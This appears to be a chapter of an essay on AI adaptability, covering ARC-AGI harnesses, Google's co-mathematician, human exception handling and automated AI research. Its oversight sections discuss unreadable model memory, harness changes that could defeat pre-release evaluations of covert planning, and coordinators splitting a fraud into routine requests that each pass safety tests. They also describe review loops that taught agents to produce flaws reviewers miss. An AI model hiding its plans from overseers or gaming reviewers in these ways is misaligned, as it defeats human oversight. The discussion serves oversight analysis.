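*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system of this sort. ARC-AGI-2 is the puzzle test that preceded ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

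Land, an independent researcher, collected up to 29 attempts at each puzzle from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. In some attempts the models treated the grids as text, in some they treated them as pictures, and in others they wrote a program to transform them. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and chose the final guesses. The system scored 72.9 percent at $38.99 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its "X-High" reasoning setting, scored 52.9 percent at $1.90. Land also compares the system with Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0 percent, but ARC Prize attributes that score to a refinement system that the company Poetiq built around the model, rather than to the model alone.

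Land's detailed records come from a separate run on public puzzles, with 167 grids to complete. The system solved 128. Choosing the most common answers would have solved seven fewer, not counting one grid where the judges gave an answer that wasn't among the attempts. In one puzzle, 20 attempts fell into two groups that were both wrong, and the judges found the only correct attempt. On the grid where the judges gave their own answer, every attempt was wrong, but one had interpreted the layout correctly and others had correctly interpreted the arrows that controlled the colors. A judge combined these parts to get the right answer.

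In 17 cases the system produced a correct attempt but didn't choose it, often because the test grid contained something the examples hadn't shown. In one puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test added walls that blocked it. Most attempts ignored the walls, and the judges dismissed the few that handled them correctly. In another 22 cases no attempt was right, so the judges could have helped only by producing a new answer.

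*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a related method, the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its program for a single task in response to feedback. In these puzzles, the example pairs can provide some of the feedback, but as Land found, a rule can fit every example and still give the wrong answer on the test. AlphaGo Zero doesn't have this difficulty because every practice game is scored by the same rules as a real one.

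### Tools and delegation

Tools can help by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, such as a programming task. A small open model called The Duck, which won a mid-competition prize from ARC Prize, plays ARC-AGI-3 by converting each game into Python variables and writing programs to explore it.

Google's AI co-mathematician uses tools on a larger scale. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator that divides a research project into several lines of work. Each line has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. Reviewer agents look for mistakes, and all the agents share a set of files.

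The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 percent, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19 percent. The software around the model doesn't account for all of the gain. Epoch AI had limited how much text the base model could produce, whereas the co-mathematician had no such limit, could work for up to 48 hours, and could use Gemini Deep Think, another Google system, for proofs. The problems were also unreliable, since Epoch AI later found errors in 42 percent of them across all four tiers, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

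Individual cases show more clearly what the extra parts did. On one of Google's own test problems, about geometric tilings, the co-mathematician turned the main question into a standard logic problem and gave it to an existing program. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both tried to solve it by theory alone, which was much harder. In another project, a coding agent tested a mathematician's conjecture and found that it failed for n = 1 and n = 2. The coordinator dropped those cases, gave up its original strategy and asked Deep Think for a new one. Mathematicians were still checking the resulting proof when Zheng and colleagues wrote their paper.

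This looks much like adaptability. But Zheng and colleagues also write that current models' judgment is far behind people's when an unplanned difficulty arises. Some projects ended in a cycle of revisions and rejections, with the reasoning getting worse each time.

### Two ways of remembering a game

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same private ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses, so the results isolate the effect of memory unusually well. By default, neither harness gives models tools such as code execution.

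The Standard harness works with any company's model and does little more than carry the model's notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, for $26,098, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, for $18,817, though at different reasoning settings. At the "high" setting, switching to the adapter raised the score from 54.8 to 99.9 percent and cut the cost by more than half. The adapter may help largely because Astra doesn't have to work out the same thing twice. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49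 percent fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Astra was also using the adapter when it was more efficient than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness at the time. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead, the score rose to 38.3 percent and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

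A harness can also raise a score by containing the answer. The Decoder reports that testers working with Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness, with which it scored 97.1 percent on a game the testers knew but zero on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote that harness had done much of the adapting. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, consists of general features that any customer can use and, as far as anyone has reported, contains no strategy for these games.

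### Which of these is fluid intelligence?

Combining old skills counts as fluid intelligence if the system itself finds a suitable combination for an unfamiliar problem. The co-mathematician did this with the tiling problem, even though every step used a known technique. People solve most new problems in much the same way. If an engineer chose the combination in advance, as with the Duke harness, the fluid intelligence was mostly the engineer's. Land's system falls between these cases, because Land designed the procedure but the models had to find each puzzle's rule.

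A system that discovers a game's rules within a few moves and then uses them to win has picked up a skill from little experience. Astra does this with the Provider Adapter, so it shows fluid intelligence in these games, unless its developers had given it a lot of practice on similar ones. The adapter probably didn't create this ability, because stored notes can't solve a game by themselves. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play a new game badly, but that wouldn't mean they couldn't reason.

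Lasting learning means that the system keeps a new skill after the task is over. AlphaGo Zero does this, but it learns so slowly that it mainly builds crystallized intelligence. A system with the opposite weakness could master a new game in ten minutes but have to relearn it the next morning. It would have plenty of fluid intelligence, but its forgetting would make it less useful at work.

Developers can make learning last without changing a network's weights, the numbers set in training. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that edits its own stored skills and memory as it plays ARC-AGI-3's public games. The software company Agno claims that notes from GPT-5.6 raised a smaller Google model's score from 37.33 to 96.42. Agno ran this test itself, and if the notes covered the same games, they may have worked like a published walkthrough. A company could still find such notes very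 useful, since many of its problems will come up again. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that learning lasts, because a refinement loop can adjust a small network for just one puzzle.

A business could therefore get a fairly adaptable system from a network that never changes. This weakens one reason for expecting a long period of automation by trained skill, especially in work where the system can test its ideas quickly. It weakens that reason much less in a law office, where better memory won't show whether the system's theory of a case was right.

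### What an overseer can read

The same facts make it harder to judge a model's safety before release. A company might test a model with a simple harness, find that it does poorly on unfamiliar problems, and conclude that it couldn't carry out a long covert plan, but a customer could then turn on better memory. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled without any change to the model, so a change of settings might remove the protection that comes from weak reasoning. Evaluators need to test the strongest system that a customer could reasonably build around the model.

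If a system keeps what it has learned in readable notes, an overseer can at least check them, correct a mistaken belief or delete them all. The co-mathematician keeps a working paper with comments in the margins, and one mathematician found a key insight through such a comment. Notes are harder to read when a model writes them mainly for itself. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a sample from ARC Prize in which Astra recorded the state of a mechanism in a game as "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". Someone who knows the game can probably decode this, but a manager with 500 pages of such notes might not try.

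Readable notes can also be wrong in ways that readers miss. Zheng and colleagues found that repeated review sometimes taught the co-mathematician's agents to produce an argument that was still flawed, but in ways the reviewer could no longer detect. Mathematicians also tend to trust a neatly typeset document more than they should.

With the Provider Adapter, an outside overseer can't read the preserved reasoning. ARC Prize publishes replays of the games, so anyone can see what Astra did, but a replay doesn't show what the model predicted or which other moves it considered. The developer may be able to see more. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI's offices. A hospital or bank that bought the same model might have to rely on OpenAI to read the model's reasoning.

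Buyers have little reason to insist on readable memory if it gives worse results and costs more, as it did in Astra's tests. But good performance may not require unreadable memory. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from keeping a better record of the game, though ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's features separately. If a full but readable record worked nearly as well, regulators could require one in high-stakes work without much loss in performance.

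### When bounded services join up

The co-mathematician also illustrates a danger Drexler conceded, that services with strict limits might together behave like an agent. One of its agents may only search for papers or write a single program, but the whole system pursues a goal for hours, starts new lines of work when old ones fail, and chooses most of its own steps.

A few settings determine how independently the system works. Normally, a mathematician discusses the question with the coordinator, approves the goals and can intervene at any time. For the FrontierMath test, the developers skipped the discussion, set the single goal "solve the problem" and prevented the system from asking for help, so the same parts ran without human guidance. The system was still a service in one respect, because the developers had given the whole project a deadline.

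Limits on the parts alone would not have had that effect. If every sub-agent had to stop after ten minutes, a coordinator could still keep a project going for a year by starting 52,560 of them in turn. Wiping each sub-agent's memory wouldn't help much either if they all saved their results in shared files. The limits have to cover the coordinator and the shared memory, restricting total time, total spending and what carries over to the next project.

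Testing each service separately has the same weakness. One service might list a company's staff, another write a message about a late invoice, and another set up a payment page. These are ordinary office tasks, so each service could pass a safety test and still help with a fraud. An overseer who can read the coordinator's messages has a good chance of noticing the plan. But if the coordinator keeps the plan in an internal state that the overseer can't read, the overseer sees only three routine requests.

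## Whether people can handle the exceptions

A firm that automates by trained skill needs exception handlers, people who take over when its systems can't adapt to a situation. Such cases are rare, which makes exception handling look cheap but also makes it hard for people to do well.

### Management by exception

Large organizations worked this way long before AI. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that routine details never reached him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) starts from a model of such organizations. Each worker has a knowledge level z and faces a problem of random difficulty, both between 0 and 1. The worker solves the problem if z is at least as high as the difficulty, and otherwise asks a specialist, called a solver. Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, whether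 or not the solver knows the answer.

Workers get stuck on a share 1 − z of their problems, so one solver has time for

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If h is 0.5 and z is 0.9, a solver can support 20 workers. If AI systems do the routine work and their z rises to 0.99, a solver can support 200. A few knowledgeable people could then keep a great deal of automation running. In the model, they are also the people who gain most from AI that can work by itself.

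This favorable case depends on some strong assumptions. Workers in the model always know when they are stuck, whereas a trained system may give a confident wrong answer without requesting help. Problems in the model also arise independently, so the requests never all come at once, and solvers keep their knowledge even if they never do routine work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned the last of these assumptions in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and an operator stood by. Designers often considered the operator unreliable and automated whatever they could. The operator was left with the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate, which were often the hardest.

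Operators also lose the skill to do these tasks. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching a computer run the process, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and that requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, which isn't possible for someone who has to take over within seconds.

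Watching the computer is no easier. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the computer instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to stay alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is wrong.

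Improving the automation makes these problems worse, because operators get less practice at handling failures. If a system fails only once every five years, they get almost none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have this experience.

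### Air France flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official account by the French accident investigation authority, BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and two copilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

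None of the speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute, and the pilots needed to make only moderate corrections. But the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

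Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in using the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew what was coming. They had probably never learned the skill, rather than forgotten it, because automation did nearly all the flying at that height. Bainbridge feared something close to this for later generations.

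The aircraft's design also made the problem harder to diagnose. Its computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screens listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The stall warning was even more misleading. It stopped when the measured speed was very low, because the software then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again, and at least twice he responded by raising the nose.

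Other crews had lost their speed readings without straying far from their flight path, and the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities took this as a sign that the existing procedure kept the risk under control. But BEA found that those crews had repeatedly failed to use the procedure, and that crews tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. So an organization can have a good record with exceptions even though its people don't handle them well.

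### Working without the AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

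The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

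This doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the study compared two short periods in one country, so seasonal changes, other trends or a different mix of patients could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

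A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from the first period to the last. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

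The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would be of little help to exception handlers, who, like the Polish doctors, are still using the system when they have to work without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

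If AI did cause the Polish decline, occasional practice may not be enough to prevent a similar one. Almost half of the colonoscopies Budzyń and colleagues counted after the software arrived were done without it, so the doctors were getting regular practice. They may have lost a habit of attention rather than a skill. Pedersen and colleagues mention a study in which doctors' eyes moved over a shorter distance when they used AI.

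### Where new experts would come from

Automation could also reduce the number of people who become experts. Junior lawyers learn partly by drafting routine contracts for senior lawyers to correct. If AI drafts the contracts, the firm saves money but may later have nobody to promote.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which people spend T years as novices and another T as experts. Novices accept low pay for routine work because it lets them pick up tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience and can't easily write down. When machines do the routine work, novices spend less time with experts. Let g be the annual growth rate of output per person, x the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, θ a measure of how widely experts differ in that knowledge, and a the share of entry-level tasks that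 machines take over. The growth rate then falls by

(1 + g) × [1 − (1 − ax^(1/θ))^(θ/T)].

With growth of 2 percent, an x of 65 percent, a θ of 0.5 and a T of 20 years, automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks lowers growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Automating 30 percent lowers it by about 0.35 points. In the 30 percent case, output is about 7 percent higher after ten years than without the automation, but almost 20 percent lower after a century.

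Ide presents these figures as an illustration rather than a forecast, and they leave out any new junior jobs and any inventions that AI makes possible. They also measure average output, not the ability to deal with emergencies. The slow timing still matters for the trained-skill scenario, because firms can mostly rely on experts who learned their trade before the period began if it lasts ten years, but not if it lasts much longer. For example, if a group of people had once done a job by hand and 5 percent of those remaining left it each year, half the group would be gone after about 14 years.

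AI assistants could pass on some of what experts know. Ide finds that they would partly make up for the lost training, but might also give novices less reason to learn by doing. Assistants that relied on trained skill would also help least with unfamiliar problems, which are the ones exception handlers would get.

### A thousand vehicles in a blackout

Even highly skilled people can't help if too many systems need them at once. As an illustration, suppose a company runs N = 1,000 driverless vehicles, and each needs t = 2 minutes of human help every T = 10 hours, or 600 minutes. The average number of operators at work is

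Nt/T = 1,000 × 2/600,

or about 3. Then a blackout turns off the traffic lights, and each vehicle asks for help every 10 minutes. The company now needs 1,000 × 2/10 = 200 operators.

Suppose the company has ten operators on duty, three times as many as it usually needs. Together they can answer five requests a minute, but the vehicles at first make 100 a minute. Soon only about 50 vehicles are moving at any moment, and the others each wait about three hours for help.

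Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a milder version of this problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses. News reports showed its cars stopped at junctions, blocking traffic, and Waymo suspended the service that evening. The company explained a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that they can go. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many requests came in at once that some answers were delayed.

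Almost any driver could have answered one of these requests, so the staff's skill wasn't the problem. Because the requests had a common cause, the usual average was a poor guide to how many people the company needed. Stopping to ask is a sensible precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars doing it can block an ambulance.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. If this reduced requests by 95 percent, the number of operators needed in the illustration would fall from 200 to 10. But Waymo's engineers could make this change because they had seen what went wrong, and the next unexpected problem may be different.

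### Designing for the exceptions

Companies can make exceptions easier to handle, though usually with some drawbacks. The simplest method is to have the system stop by itself, which Bainbridge recommended wherever shutdown is easy and cheap. A payroll program can stop and wait until morning, but an aircraft in flight can't. If a failure would cause damage within seconds, people can't respond in time, so the response has to be automatic. She thought engineers should not build a plant if they can't make that response reliable and the damage would be unacceptable.

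A system should also fail in a way that people notice. Automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, and the operator then takes over a process that is already out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted computers to monitor for unusual changes even while correcting them. She added that if a person has to check a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

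To keep people in practice, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so simulator training has to teach general ways of solving problems. The flight 447 investigators likewise recommended regular compulsory exercises in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude.

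Practice without AI can be expensive, and it may also harm customers or patients. A review of 20 randomized trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic with 1,000 patients a year switched the AI off for 100 of them, it would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. The number may be lower, because more recent studies of ordinary clinics have found less benefit from AI, but the clinic would still find it hard to explain the policy to the patients affected.

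A company could also use AI only to advise people, who would keep doing the routine work. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that only advises reduces earnings inequality, while AI that works by itself increases it, but the economy produces less when AI only advises. People would get more practice this way, though perhaps not the right kind. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who merely follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking for themselves.

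Limiting the number of systems is the most reliable protection against a flood of requests. In the illustration, ten operators could support 3,000 vehicles on an ordinary day but only 50 in the blackout. Before letting a company add vehicles, a regulator could require it to show how it would clear its fleet from the road on a very bad day. The company wouldn't need an operator for every stopped car if the cars could at least park themselves out of the way.

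### Where human handling is likely to work

People can be excellent at unfamiliar problems when they have time to think. An insurance company, for example, could automate most of its claims and still handle the exceptions well. A difficult claim can usually wait a week, and the person who takes it over can read the whole file. If a flood produces 10,000 unusual claims at once, the company can make emergency payments and work through the rest over several months. It can also give its staff a regular share of ordinary claims, so that they keep their skills and new employees can learn.

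Even there, the staff can help only if difficult claims reach them. The system has to flag unusual claims, and when it misses one, the customer needs a way to reach someone with the authority to change the decision. The company could also have people check a random sample of the claims the system classifies as routine. If 1 percent of those are misclassified, a random sample of 500 has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one, though the person checking still has to notice the mistake.

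Controlling an electricity grid is much less suitable. A fault can spread within seconds, operators can't simply turn everything off while they think, and a storm may cause many faults at once. People can still repair equipment and plan how to restore power, but automatic protection has to contain the initial damage. If it fails to contain a new kind of fault, the operators take over when the problem is already large and they have little time to understand it.

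Success also makes these arrangements harder to keep. After five years without a serious failure, spare operators and practice sessions look like waste. A company that cuts them can charge less than one that doesn't, and may seem just as safe until the next blackout.

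## Whether automating AI research brings adaptable agents sooner

Companies that find exception handlers costly or unreliable have another reason to want machines that can cope with exceptions. AI systems may help build such machines, because AI research is one of the jobs they are starting to automate. If trained skill alone can greatly speed up that research, the period in which AI systems have only trained skill could end sooner.

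### Two loops

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two ways AI can improve AI. In the first, a system produces new knowledge, developers train the next system on it, and that system produces better knowledge. AlphaGo Zero improved this way by learning from its own games. In the second, research improves how a system learns or reasons, so that it gets more out of what it knows.

Suppose a company wants a model that can settle insurance disputes. In the knowledge loop, its current model writes and settles 100,000 imaginary disputes, then checks each settlement against the policy. The company trains a successor on the best examples. The successor handles insurance disputes better but learns other trades no faster than the current model does. In the method loop, the current model helps find a training method that needs only 50 disputes and would probably need few examples in other trades too.

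The knowledge loop extends automation by trained skill to one trade after another, while the method loop would end that kind of automation. Cotton-Barratt expects the two loops to be connected, since a system might go through many rounds of adding knowledge before finding a basic improvement in reasoning. He also thinks the knowledge loop could plausibly transform the world by itself, without strongly superhuman fluid intelligence.

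### Searching without much insight

A system that is poor at unfamiliar problems can still discover something new if it can test enough guesses. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated search that made about 700 overnight attempts to improve the training of a small language model. Only 20 of the changes survived, but they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent and also worked on a model twice as deep. The 97 percent failure rate hardly mattered because each test used few resources.

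If one guess in 1,000 leads to an advance, 5,000 independent guesses have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. At $1 a test, testing them all costs $5,000. But the value of some ideas may be visible only in a very large model. If each test costs $1 million, the same search costs $5 billion, and a person who can pick out the 50 most promising ideas is very valuable.

Agents can also search for improvements to themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several such projects. In one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps versions according to their scores on programming tests. This is close to the method loop, although parts of the search process stay fixed.

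All of these searches need a score to optimize, and adaptability is hard to score because practice soon makes a fixed set of puzzles familiar. Developers could use new puzzles in each round, but someone would have to keep inventing ones that were unfamiliar in new ways.

### The work that stays slow

Amdahl's law applies to research as it does to trading. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, the whole runs

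1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast. A discovery that was ten years away at the old pace would then be less than three years away. Even if AI did its 80 percent instantly, research would be only five times as fast.

Some of the remaining work is deciding which experiments are worth running, and some of the delay comes from running them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI agents suggest 100 times as many ideas but the company can't test any more than before, the agents help only by suggesting better ones.

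### When research speeds itself up

The calculation above treats the AI as fixed, but faster research should produce better AI, which could speed up research again. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether research could keep accelerating this way without more computer chips. They assume that AI already does all the research.

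Their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but further improvements also get harder to find. If r is greater than 1, so that doubling the effort more than doubles the efficiency, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. Each doubling of efficiency takes

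2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and therefore two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number keeps growing by half each time, the first three doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, although physical limits would stop the process before then.

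Progress could be very fast even if r were below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Eth and Davidson estimate from past progress in several kinds of software that r is between about 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, since much of the past progress may have come from researchers having more computing power for experiments every year. But more efficient software would reduce the computing power that experiments need, and small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Each new generation also takes time to train, but Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, because companies could use some of the gains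 in efficiency to shorten training.

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much past progress was of this kind. They give an extreme case in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power used for training, and capability is

C = min(A, T) × T.

Once A is greater than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more computing power.

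*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and rest on weak data. For example, counts of published papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields.

A more precise value of r would not settle the trained-skill question. AI that could do every part of AI research would already have to handle many unfamiliar problems, so r mostly describes how fast progress might be after adaptable AI researchers exist. Much of the evidence for r also concerns how much better software lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, but a model that costs half as much to train may need just as many examples to learn a new trade.

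### Acceleration with people still involved

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers research shared between people and AI. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. This happens if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

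The paper measures capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. It roughly estimates the return to research at 1 and the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent (1/6.5). For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

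The rate could still be above the threshold. They expect each point to matter more as AI improves, and if the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the rate would exceed the threshold. The threshold may also be wrong. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, but also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold. If that estimate is right and effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. Effort may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

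The finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is tentative. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the team call their estimates very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Sales of AI services could also speed up AI research, because companies can spend the income on chips and data. Profits from AI that relies on trained skill would then help pay for the research that replaces it with adaptable agents. Political opposition could slow this. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

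### Faster at what?

AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose training a model has two stages, each costing $50 million. If AI makes one stage ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from $100 million to $55 million, but further improvements to that stage can't bring the total below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. It ends unless AI starts to improve the other stage.

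AI will probably help most where researchers can check results easily, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. Finding a way for models to learn from few examples is probably one of the harder problems, because a fair test needs occupations or games that the model has never practised. AI could therefore advance very quickly in programming and mathematics without becoming much more adaptable.

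Cunningham and colleagues do allow that a narrow system optimizing only for a higher benchmark score might come across an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while people use it. The knowledge loop would then have started the method loop without anyone needing much insight beforehand.

### What the companies report

AI companies have published figures on their own research that outsiders mostly can't check. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the share was less than 5 percent before the preview release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic also says that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code measure activity better than research, since an engineer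 with an AI assistant may simply write longer programs.

Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

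The company also reported no sustained twofold acceleration, as Amdahl's law would suggest. If the 26 percent that Claude led had taken no time, and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably helped with the rest too, but it would have had to save a lot of time there to double the pace of research.

OpenAI's researchers are also using agents much more. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The researchers evidently find the agents useful or are strongly encouraged to use them, but the chart doesn't show how much sooner they make discoveries.

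### Two projects that failed

Kirgis and colleagues ran a small outside check. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the answers could not have been available to any AI system. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each project, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference.

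One project was about the personas that language models adopt. The other involved models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a way to detect when new data differ from what such a model was built for, an ability that a brittle system badly needs.

The agents completed all the engineering, though nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents surveyed the literature, fixed faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

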